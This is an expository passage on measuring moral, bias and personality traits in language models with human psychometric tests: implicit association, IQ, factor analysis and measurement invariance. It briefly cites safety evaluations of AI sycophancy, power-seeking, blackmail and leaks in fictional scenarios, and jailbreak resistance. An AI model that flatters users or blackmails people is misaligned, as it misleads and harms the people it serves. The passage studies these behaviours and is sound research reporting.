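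GPT-5 may still have the association despite this result. A model that follows a sorting rule almost perfectly will make no extra errors, however closely it links men with careers. The word-pairing test has no correct answers, so an association can show up more easily in its results.

### Reasoning and its length

A model's score on the word test can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones repeated the test on the 15 stereotypes where Bai and colleagues had found consistent results. They tested each stereotype 50 times per model, with and without reasoning.

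| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | .41 | .13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .59 | .18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .52 | .49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .46 |

The comparisons are not equally good, because Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on, while the OpenAI figures come from two different models and Llama was only told to think step by step. Jia and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the score. Reasoning therefore lowers the score in some models and leaves it unchanged in others.

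To learn why reasoning helps, Apsel and Jones tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore", which often precedes words like "peace", and "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Models paired these words with pleasant and unpleasant terms as expected, and reasoning did not change this. So reasoning does not weaken learned associations in general. It may instead help a model recognize that a list concerns race or gender and apply its developer's training about stereotypes.

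Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, count the tokens of reasoning a model writes before it answers and use that count as a substitute for reaction time. They ask the model to classify a name such as Steve under a stereotypical rule, for example that men go with careers and women with family, or under the reversed rule. In their illustration, Steve takes 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one.

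Across ten association tests and 20 prompt wordings, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B generally wrote more under the reversed rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender. Lee and Lai think this was probably due to its safety training, because Claude flagged or rejected some of the socially sensitive pairings.

Token count does measure work, since each token requires computation. But the human test depends on people having too little time to think, whereas a long chain of reasoning is the closest a model comes to thinking a question over. A model may also use extra tokens to check an unusual instruction or discuss whether it is offensive. Claude's reversed pattern suggests that the count partly reflects how a model treats sensitive topics.

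*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* uses a method that doesn't involve reasoning. It builds a network from the words that models give as free associations and simulates how activation spreads through it. If "doctor" activates "man" more strongly than "woman", the network contains a gender stereotype. This comparison doesn't require measuring the model's reaction time.

### What "implicit" can mean for a model

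Psychologists use "implicit" for automatic mental processes, and sometimes loosely for any test that does not ask about an attitude openly. Oldenhof and colleagues distinguish the two meanings. An indirect test conceals its question, but people may still answer it deliberately.

To see which description fits the word-pairing test, they gave it to 40 Dutch speakers. The participants averaged .84, close to the highest-scoring models, and sorted every word according to the stereotype in 100 of 160 rounds. They had apparently recognised the two kinds of Dutch and applied a rule to the whole list, so the test does not seem to measure automatic associations even in people. The result also bears on Bai and colleagues' remark that GPT-4 associates "black" with negative words more consistently than people do. They compared GPT-4's answers on a word list with people's results on a timed test, and people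 may look just as consistent when they fill in the list. The comparison has limits, because linking Straattaal with migrants is partly knowledge of who speaks it, whereas many people asked to write "black" or "white" after "horrible" would see what the task was about and object.

Indirect tests for people are meant to avoid relying on introspection and to reduce the effect of wanting to look good. Nobody has established that a language model can introspect on its attitudes, so the first purpose may not apply to models. But models are trained to reject openly prejudiced statements, and a list of words and two names resembles such a statement less than a question about women's abilities does. "Implicit bias" in a model can therefore reasonably mean a stereotype that the model rejects when asked about it, but that affects its answers when nothing in the task brings up prejudice.

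When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers, it largely failed to find bias in them. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), however, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings after a prompt designed to make it question them. Such a prompt should not have helped if the bias were implicit in the sense of being inaccessible to the model. A simpler explanation for why ChatGPT did not point out the bias earlier is that the pairing task did not include a review.

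Across the models and prompts that Oldenhof and colleagues tested, word-pairing scores correlated at .58 with direct ratings of how strongly Straattaal goes with a migration background. In people, the timed test and the ratings correlated at .19. They suggest that both prompts draw on the same learned associations. The two scores should therefore not be taken to mean that a model holds two separate attitudes.

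Bai and colleagues seem to have become more careful about the term "implicit bias". Their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, called the score "LLM Implicit Bias", while the published version calls the method a word association test. They do not think developers should aim for a model with no stereotypical associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

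## Intelligence tests and the separation of moral scores from ability

Recognising a stereotype takes knowledge, and finding the morally relevant fact in a story takes careful reading. A model's moral or social bias score may therefore partly reflect its general ability. Early tests of moral knowledge had the same problem. When Hartshorne and May held intelligence constant, most of the relationship between two of their tests and honesty across classrooms disappeared. To separate moral scores from ability in models, researchers first have to measure ability, and many have borrowed their methods from intelligence testing.

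### Scoring by norms and by items

Modern intelligence tests keep Binet's idea of arranging items by difficulty, but they no longer report a mental age. The tester compares a person's total with those of a norm group, a representative sample of people of the same age. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds the group's average, then

IQ = 100 + 15z.

Suppose 30-year-olds average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8. A 30-year-old who scores 60 has a z-score of 1.25 and an IQ of about 119. The same score would give a higher IQ at an age with a lower average because, as *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) points out, IQ reflects standing among same-age peers rather than absolute performance.

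Item response theory works with single items instead of totals. In its two-parameter form, the probability that someone with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination a describes how sharply that chance rises around that point. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a respondent with an ability of 1 has a 68% chance, and one with an ability of 0 has a 32% chance.

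This lets researchers compare respondents who answered different items, which is useful for AI because tests quickly become too easy for new models. The research group Epoch AI fits a similar curve to each of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to put old and new models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method works best if items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, which adds people to the scale, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

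### Models on intelligence tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They left out subtests that require hand movements, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models mostly scored above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting missing parts of a picture, all but one scored below the first percentile. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81 (10th percentile), compared with 145 (99.9th percentile) on verbal comprehension.

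The average of those two scores is 113, which would describe a person of slightly above-average ability all round. A single number is useful for people because their abilities correlate. Someone with an excellent vocabulary will probably do reasonably well on visual puzzles, but that inference clearly failed for these models.

Even high scores may not reflect the same abilities in models as in people. In the Wechsler memory test, a person has to remember up to nine digits after hearing them, while a model can copy them from its prompt. Models may also have seen the test items or similar ones in training, which can inflate scores, as Ye and colleagues note. The choice of norms is also arbitrary, because a model has no age. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) compared models with people aged 25 to 29, but comparison with another age group could have given the same answers a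 different IQ.

Human tests were too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote nine harder ones with 428 items, including number sequences up to 1,600 entries long. They gave these to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and to OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 20% chance of solving an item, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a chance of about 93%.

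Progress depended heavily on the format. Models nearly mastered algebra problems about balanced scales when they were written in words, but improved much more slowly when the same equations appeared as pictures. They hardly improved at finding the missing part of an image. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' design, though they also mention a shortage of suitable training images. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the size of the gap between verbal and visual performance at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

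Matrix puzzles show how much changing a test's format can matter. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits so that text-only models could take the test, and found that models consistently chose the right completion. For example, a grid might have the rows 2 4 6 and 3 5 7, followed by 4 6 and a gap. A model must still find the rule, but a person looking at shapes must first notice whether size, shading or number changes, and converting the shapes to digits removes that step.

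### A general factor across models

Spearman inferred a general factor from the positive correlations between schoolchildren's results, and the same pattern appears in models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models in a public repository and analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with 40–50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation is .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68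 between those in different categories.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension and reasoning correlated at .51, so the factors were not independent. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test batteries that cover too few kinds of ability.

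The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks and found that the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. With four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even in random numbers.

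A general factor can reflect something other than a general ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Newer models have likewise tended to be larger and to use more compute (the amount of calculation) in training. If two tests each correlate at .80 with compute and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at .64. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that samples spanning many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping texts and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. IQ testers account for age by comparing people of the same age, but there are no such established norms for models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead includes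 compute in its statistical model, in which a small number of skills grow as compute increases.

One number captures most of the differences in test performance, and this matters more for separating ability from morality than what causes the factor. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found another pattern after removing the main dimension from 39 benchmarks, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models.

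### Defining general AI by human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. The theory places general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. The paper uses ten broad areas and gives each a weight of 10%.

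| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, and because the abilities are weighted equally, a model can make up for a missing one with points from others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that research on people cannot show whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines. It also points out that the theory does not determine the weights or how to adapt the tests.

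Krakauer makes the more basic objection that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. On Ilić and Gignac's similar reading, even weak models can show general intelligence as long as their abilities rise and fall together, so calling a model 57% of the way to AGI would make little sense.

None of the ten areas is moral judgement, so a system could score 100% and still be dishonest. The closest is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, which counts as part of reasoning and is as useful for deceiving people as for helping them.

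### Does a moral score measure anything besides ability?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a test needs discriminant validity as well as convergent validity. A test has discriminant validity if it correlates more strongly with other tests of the same property than with tests of different properties. If an honesty test correlates at .30 with other honesty tests and at .80 with vocabulary, it probably measures vocabulary more than honesty.

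Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this idea to AI safety tests, including several on morality and social bias. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This component explained 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores.

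| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing by stereotype when the text gives no answer | −.37 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Finding the answer that the text gives | +.77 |
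| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | +.29 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | +.33 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at .68 on average, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than many of them did with each other. Ren and colleagues call presenting such capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing." They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge mostly rise with capability, while scores on tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they advise measuring the correlation each time instead of relying on that distinction.

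They also treat the negative correlations as low, which is misleading. Discriminant validity depends on the size of a correlation, whatever its sign, and with a correlation of −.67, capability predicts sycophancy rather well. The test may still measure a separate tendency that becomes stronger as models improve, but a developer could apparently get a better sycophancy score by releasing a weaker model.

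*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. Model rankings on ethics and bias tests correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. Desai and colleagues also used a simple form of item response theory to predict held-back answers, first from one ability shared by two tests and then from a separate ability for each. When they paired ethics tests with capability tests, using separate abilities improved the prediction by only .012, on a measure where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was equally small for pairs of capability tests. It was .062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of not refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference between abilities.

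BBQ is an example of how a social bias test can end up measuring reasoning. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Their accuracy score averages ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so the unambiguous half may explain much of this relationship. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

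Another test in the same collection has the opposite problem. Models use details such as education, race and gender to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the test penalises differences between groups. A model with more accurate information about real inequality may produce larger differences and score worse.

These findings do not extend to every test in use. Desai and colleagues could not include the word-association test by Bai and colleagues because it had no licence. *MoReBench*, which scores how models analyse moral cases, correlated at only −.12 to .43 with user preference and with tests of general reasoning, mathematics and programming. However, those figures come from leading reasoning models, and correlations shrink when all respondents are of similar ability. Kasat and colleagues found no significant link between the length or complexity of models' explanations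 and their Kohlberg stage, but with 13 models they could have detected only a strong link.

Size also predicts how closely models match human moral preferences. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas about self-driving cars and measured how far their preferences were from people's. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. Larger models may be closer because they follow the scenarios more reliably, not because they have better values. A model that chooses at random shows no preference for saving more lives, or for people over pets, so its preferences are far from the human average. But Kirgis found that more capable models were further from human moral judgements in short scenarios, so the direction of the effect depends on the test.

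Tests of conduct provide better evidence of measuring something beyond ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models of similar capability, measured by two knowledge tests. The developer still accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and over half of it in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Evidently, what a company trains for matters as well as how capable its models are. The paper also shows how easily small samples mislead. Two of its safety tests correlated at −.64 across the first seven models but at .02 across 18.

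### Removing ability from a correlation

Suppose a moral test correlates at .50 with good behaviour across a set of models. The moral score also correlates at .70 with ability, and behaviour correlates at .60 with ability. If ability were the only link between the moral score and behaviour, they would correlate at .70 × .60 = .42. A partial correlation estimates what remains when ability is held constant:

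r = (.50 − .70 × .60) ÷ √((1 − .70²)(1 − .60²)) = .08 ÷ .57 ≈ .14.

The test adds little to what an ability test already predicts, though it seemed to predict behaviour fairly well. With 53 models, the number Desai and colleagues used, the standard error of the link that remains once ability is accounted for would be about .14, so that link could easily be due to chance. The estimate would be even less certain if some of the models were related.

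Even a partial correlation of .14 may be too high. If the ability measure had a reliability of .80, its true correlations with the other two measures would be stronger than the observed ones, and correcting for this would lower the partial correlation to about −.05. But holding ability constant can also remove too much, because a capable model may behave better through understanding what hurts people, and that understanding is removed too. A partial correlation near zero therefore means that the moral test does not improve the prediction, though the models' good behaviour could still be partly moral.

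Experiments can separate ability from morality more clearly than statistics can. A researcher could train three copies of one model, the first on considerate conduct, the second on mathematics and the third on neutral text. If a test measures moral tendencies, the first copy's score should rise even if its capability stays the same, and the second copy's score should not change as its capability rises. Researchers who cannot train the models themselves can compare equally capable models from different developers, as Wang and colleagues did, though their models also differ in many other ways.

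Control items help show why a model fails. In the story about Ethan's visit to a home for a rescue cat, a researcher could replace the thin, badly dressed children with signs of a faulty boiler, mentioned just as briefly among the same irrelevant details. A model that misses both has trouble picking out important facts. If it reliably notices the boiler but overlooks the children, poor reading probably doesn't explain the failure.

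Moral tests need a control for format as well as ability. Desai and colleagues could predict the correlation between two benchmarks better from whether both used a language model as judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske's solution to this problem was to measure every property by several methods. For a moral test, that means comparing multiple-choice and free-text versions with ability tests in both formats. If the two moral versions agree with each other more than either agrees with an ability test in its own format, the agreement is unlikely to come from format or ability alone.

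## Checking whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people

Even if ability and format cannot explain a model's moral score, the score may not mean what it would mean for a person. Psychologists faced this problem when they first gave the same test to different groups of people. Two US Army recruits, one from Ohio and one newly arrived from Naples, could be equally intelligent, but the one from Ohio was far more likely to answer correctly that Crisco was a food.

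### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level answer alike whichever group they belong to. William Meredith, an American psychologist, gave a formal definition in 1993:

F(x | trait = t, group = g) = F(x | trait = t).

F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the equation has to hold for every trait level and every group. If a researcher already knows a respondent's trait level, learning whether the respondent is a person or a language model should not change the predicted answers.

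Nobody can observe the trait level directly, so researchers check invariance through a factor model of each item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

The loading is how strongly the item depends on the trait, as in Spearman's analysis of school results. The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the average of a reference group. They fit the equation to both groups, then require more and more of its parameters to be the same in both.

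| What has to match | What a match allows |
|---|---|
| Which items belong to which factor | Saying that the test has the same broad structure in both groups |
| Loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other measures |
| Intercepts | Comparing average scores |
| Amount of noise | Comparing how precisely the items measure the trait |

Lin holds that researchers should show that the intercepts match before they compare a model's average with a human average. On a scale with only a few answer options, the thresholds must match instead, meaning that people and models move from "neutral" to "agree" at the same trait level.

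Suppose that answers to "I comfort people who are upset" follow 3.0 + 0.5 × compassion in people and 4.0 + 0.5 × compassion in a model, with compassion measured in human standard deviations from the human average. A person and the model both average 4.0 on items like this one. The person's compassion is (4.0 − 3.0) ÷ 0.5 = 2, higher than about 98% of people's. The model's is (4.0 − 4.0) ÷ 0.5 = 0, the human average. The person's score could still be compared with other people's.

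The usual statistical check, which tests for equal intercepts, can miss this error. If the model's intercept is one point higher on every item, its answers look the same as if it were two standard deviations more compassionate, and the analysis will count the shift as compassion. The check can detect the shift only if answers to some items shift differently from others. Reverse-keyed items help because compassion and response bias push the answers to them in opposite directions. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has none, so models could pass the check on it and the comparison with people could still be wrong.

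### Looking for the human factors in models' answers

Most attempts have failed before the step that compares intercepts. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 personas taken from the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. In people, the items for each of the five traits form their own factor, and reverse-keyed items load on it with the opposite sign. None of the three models produced five such factors.

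The table shows how well two versions of the expected structure reproduced the correlations among each trait's items, averaged over the five traits. One version has a single factor per trait, and the other splits each trait into three narrower factors, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. A fit index of 1 is perfect, and the conventional minimum is .95. The models could see their earlier answers.

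| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | Fit with one factor | Fit with three narrower factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit with one factor, so its items correlate for some reason other than the intended trait. On the simpler structure, people also fall short of .95, and GPT-4 matches them. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought human data to or near acceptable fit, but the calculation for that version found no solution for any of the models. Because the basic structure did not fit, Sühr and colleagues had no grounds for comparing loadings and intercepts.

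*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in Britain with three GPT models, each run about 400 times without personas. The people and models answered the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. People's HEXACO answers grouped roughly as intended, though into seven factors instead of six. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first HEXACO factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, which is what response bias would produce. Within each of these two models, answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to justify a factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis for both questionnaires.

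From average scores alone, Peereboom and colleagues would have reported that GPT-3.5 was more sadistic than people. But across its runs, honesty-humility correlated positively with all four dark traits, at about +.40, whereas in people these correlations range from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were about −.23, in the same direction as people's, and a researcher who ran no further checks might have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4.

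*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a full invariance test comparing real respondents with ones simulated by a language model. The simulated answers came close to the real medians. But a four-factor structure fitted the two groups unacceptably, at .894 on the same index, even before the researchers required any loadings to match, and each further requirement made the fit worse. The problem also appears outside personality and the dark traits. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker found that none of six models reproduced the four humour styles that a standard questionnaire distinguishes.

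### A study of 244 models

The studies of GPT models treated repeated runs or personas as respondents. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, instead tested 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items in five candidate Big Five inventories were suitable for describing language models. Items in their original wording, written for humans, failed, but adapted items could pass. They then gave the best inventory to all the models.

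Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. How serious a problem this is depends on the source of the other 97%. If it were all chance variation between runs, averaging 100 runs per model would give scores with a reliability of about .76. If it came from the wording of the prompts, averaging repeated runs of one prompt would make the score more precise, but it would still be misleading.

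The five traits did not appear as separate dimensions either. Four of them correlated at .92 or more, so a model's score on one closely predicted its scores on the other three. Suitable wording was evidently not enough to make the inventory work as it does in people. The single dimension underlying these four traits may be a tendency to describe oneself favourably, since comparisons of base models with their instruction-trained versions suggested that alignment training had shifted scores towards socially approved traits. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores in language models do not measure anything equivalent to human personality.

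There is less evidence for moral questionnaires. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* uses a Norwegian sample for comparison. In that sample, care and fairness correlate at .61, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups are only .08 to .37. Yu and colleagues compared the directions that represent the foundations inside their 14 models. Loyalty and authority had nearly the same direction in all 14, much as one would expect from people's answers. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and purity was separate from the other foundations in 12.

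These directions come from the models' processing of short scenarios, so they do not show how questionnaire answers would group. The way people's answers group also varies between cultures, so a model that differs from the Norwegian pattern may resemble people somewhere else.

### The argument for giving up human tests

In *Position*, first released in 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests instead. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

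Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without validating the test again for models. Their argument starts from how psychologists make a personality inventory. Psychologists choose a population, such as English-speaking adults, try out items on a sample of it, and keep those that relate to the intended traits as planned. The scoring relies on these results. In a model, the items may relate to the traits differently. The traits themselves may also be the wrong ones, because the Big Five summarise how people differ, and people have bodies and social lives.

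An item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things illustrates the first problem. In 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait explained .60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism, at .24. The example is rough because 18 of the inventory's 60 items got the same answer in every run and had to be left out.

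They also object to treating similar averages as evidence of a human-like personality. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, close to the middle of the scale. A program that always chose "agree" would score exactly 3 on a balanced scale. Finding no difference between the average model and the average person therefore barely tests whether models have a personality.

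The argument is a good reason not to interpret a human trait score before checking it, but it does not show that every human test will fail the check. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and expect that some traits defined for models might overlap with human ones. A researcher could accept all their premises and still give models a human questionnaire to run the invariance test.

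### How far the objection reaches

Many researchers only want to compare models with one another. A developer choosing between two models may need to know which of them agrees more readily with sexist statements, and factor loadings from human data don't matter for that comparison. Under Lin's requirements, a study of a single model needs no invariance test, and a comparison of several models may need invariance among those models but not with people.

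But invariance among models is not guaranteed either. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured works like an intercept that varies from model to model, so two models with the same trait level can get different scores. Training can also affect some items and not others. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Further training on law would raise a model's total score without raising its general intelligence.

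Another reply is that factor analysis explains how respondents differ, so it needs respondents who differ in the trait. If GPT-4 is one individual with a perfectly stable personality, there would be no trait variation between its runs for the analysis to find. In all 401 runs, GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every item on sadistic cruelty. Either a thoroughly kind respondent or a program with one stock reply might produce this result.

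Peereboom and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that honesty should still correlate negatively with dark traits across the runs of a single individual. That does not follow, because correlations within one individual can differ from those between individuals. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. GPT-3.5's positive correlations are still evidence against the test's usefulness, because response bias explains them better than any trait does. But they do not show whether GPT-3.5 has a trait that stays constant from run to run.

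Testing many models avoids that difficulty, and factor analysis across them can succeed. Using items about models' own habits, such as refusing too many requests, Contreras (2026) found five replicable factors in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. A general lack of structure in models' answers therefore doesn't explain why the Big Five fails.

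Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found that traits relate to one another inside a language model much as they do in human ratings. They started from millions of ratings that volunteers had given to 2,000 fictional characters and calculated how closely the ratings for each pair of traits correlated. They then had Qwen 2.5-7B write responses in the style of characters at opposite ends of each trait, such as joyful and miserable, and recorded the difference in the model's activations, which gave a direction for each of 385 traits. The relations among these directions correlated at .77 with the relations among the human ratings, and at .71 excluding pairs of near-synonyms. The two main dimensions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

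In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models received a real person's answers to one psychological scale and predicted that person's answers to six others. The correlations between scales in these predictions followed the human pattern but were stronger. A matching structure appeared in the activations of large instruction-trained models but not in those of base models.

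Both results concern what models have learned about people. Geng and colleagues measured one model's impressions of characters and did not test whether the model uses the structure they found. Still, if models have learned which human traits go together, misunderstanding the words is unlikely to explain why models in the factor studies failed to reproduce the Big Five in their own answers, though those studies tested different models.

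Vasiliuk and colleagues offer more direct support for using a human test on models, since scores on their clinical inventory rose and fell as the persona prompts were meant to make them. Comparing models with people would also require both sets of scores to start from the same level and change by the same amount.

### What human questionnaires take for granted

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which capacity the models lack. Critics of using human tests on models should likewise say which of the tests' assumptions about respondents fail for models. They can name at least four such assumptions, but the evidence that these failures distort models' scores is stronger for some than for others.

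Some items assume that the test-taker has a body, such as those that mention dizziness, tears or fear of physical danger. The best evidence that such items cause problems comes from Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as empathy, values and well-being. They scored each questionnaire by the main dimension on which the models' answers differed, rather than by the official scoring key. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the 45 scores, compared with about 8% expected from random numbers.

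This component seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, their answers differed less from one another on many items, including some about mental imagery and empathy. Scores that gave the most weight to items where the differences had shrunk correlated at .86 with the component. The component was also closely related to scores on questionnaires about empathy, mindfulness and personality. Two models may therefore get different scores on all three because one claims human experiences and the other does not.

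This explanation is only partial. Human raters judged 289 of the items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how socially desirable it was to agree with it. Social desirability was more strongly associated with the component than inner life was. Together, all six properties explained 22% of the variation in how closely items were related to the component.

The HEXACO item on whether other people think of the respondent as quick-tempered assumes a life history, with years of dealings with people who remember the respondent. No measurement shows that this assumption makes the test fail in models. Plisiecki and colleagues had raters judge how far each item depended on human circumstances, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the component (−.03). But the raters barely agreed, so the result is weak evidence either way.

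Test questions about past behavior assume a stable memory. A person who says they rarely hold a grudge can think back to past quarrels. A model in a new conversation usually has only its training and the text in front of it, unless the product supplies notes from earlier conversations. The closest measured evidence of a problem here is the item-order effect that Tosato and colleagues found. It is unclear whether scores stay stable over longer periods. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues cite some studies that found similar scores on repeated testing and one that found limited stability.

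The factor model gives each respondent a single trait level, which has to hold across the whole questionnaire and in other settings. People behave differently at work and at home, but their rank order on a trait stays fairly stable. *Stick to your Role!* found a less stable rank order among characters played by models. On a 50-item Big Five test, Sühr and colleagues found that models agreed both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite. Response bias can explain that result even if each model has a single trait level. The large effect of personas on moral scores is stronger evidence against a single trait level. If a model has a different trait level for each character, the score describes the model under a particular prompt, and a comparison with people has to specify both the model and the prompt.

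## Comparing test scores with behaviour

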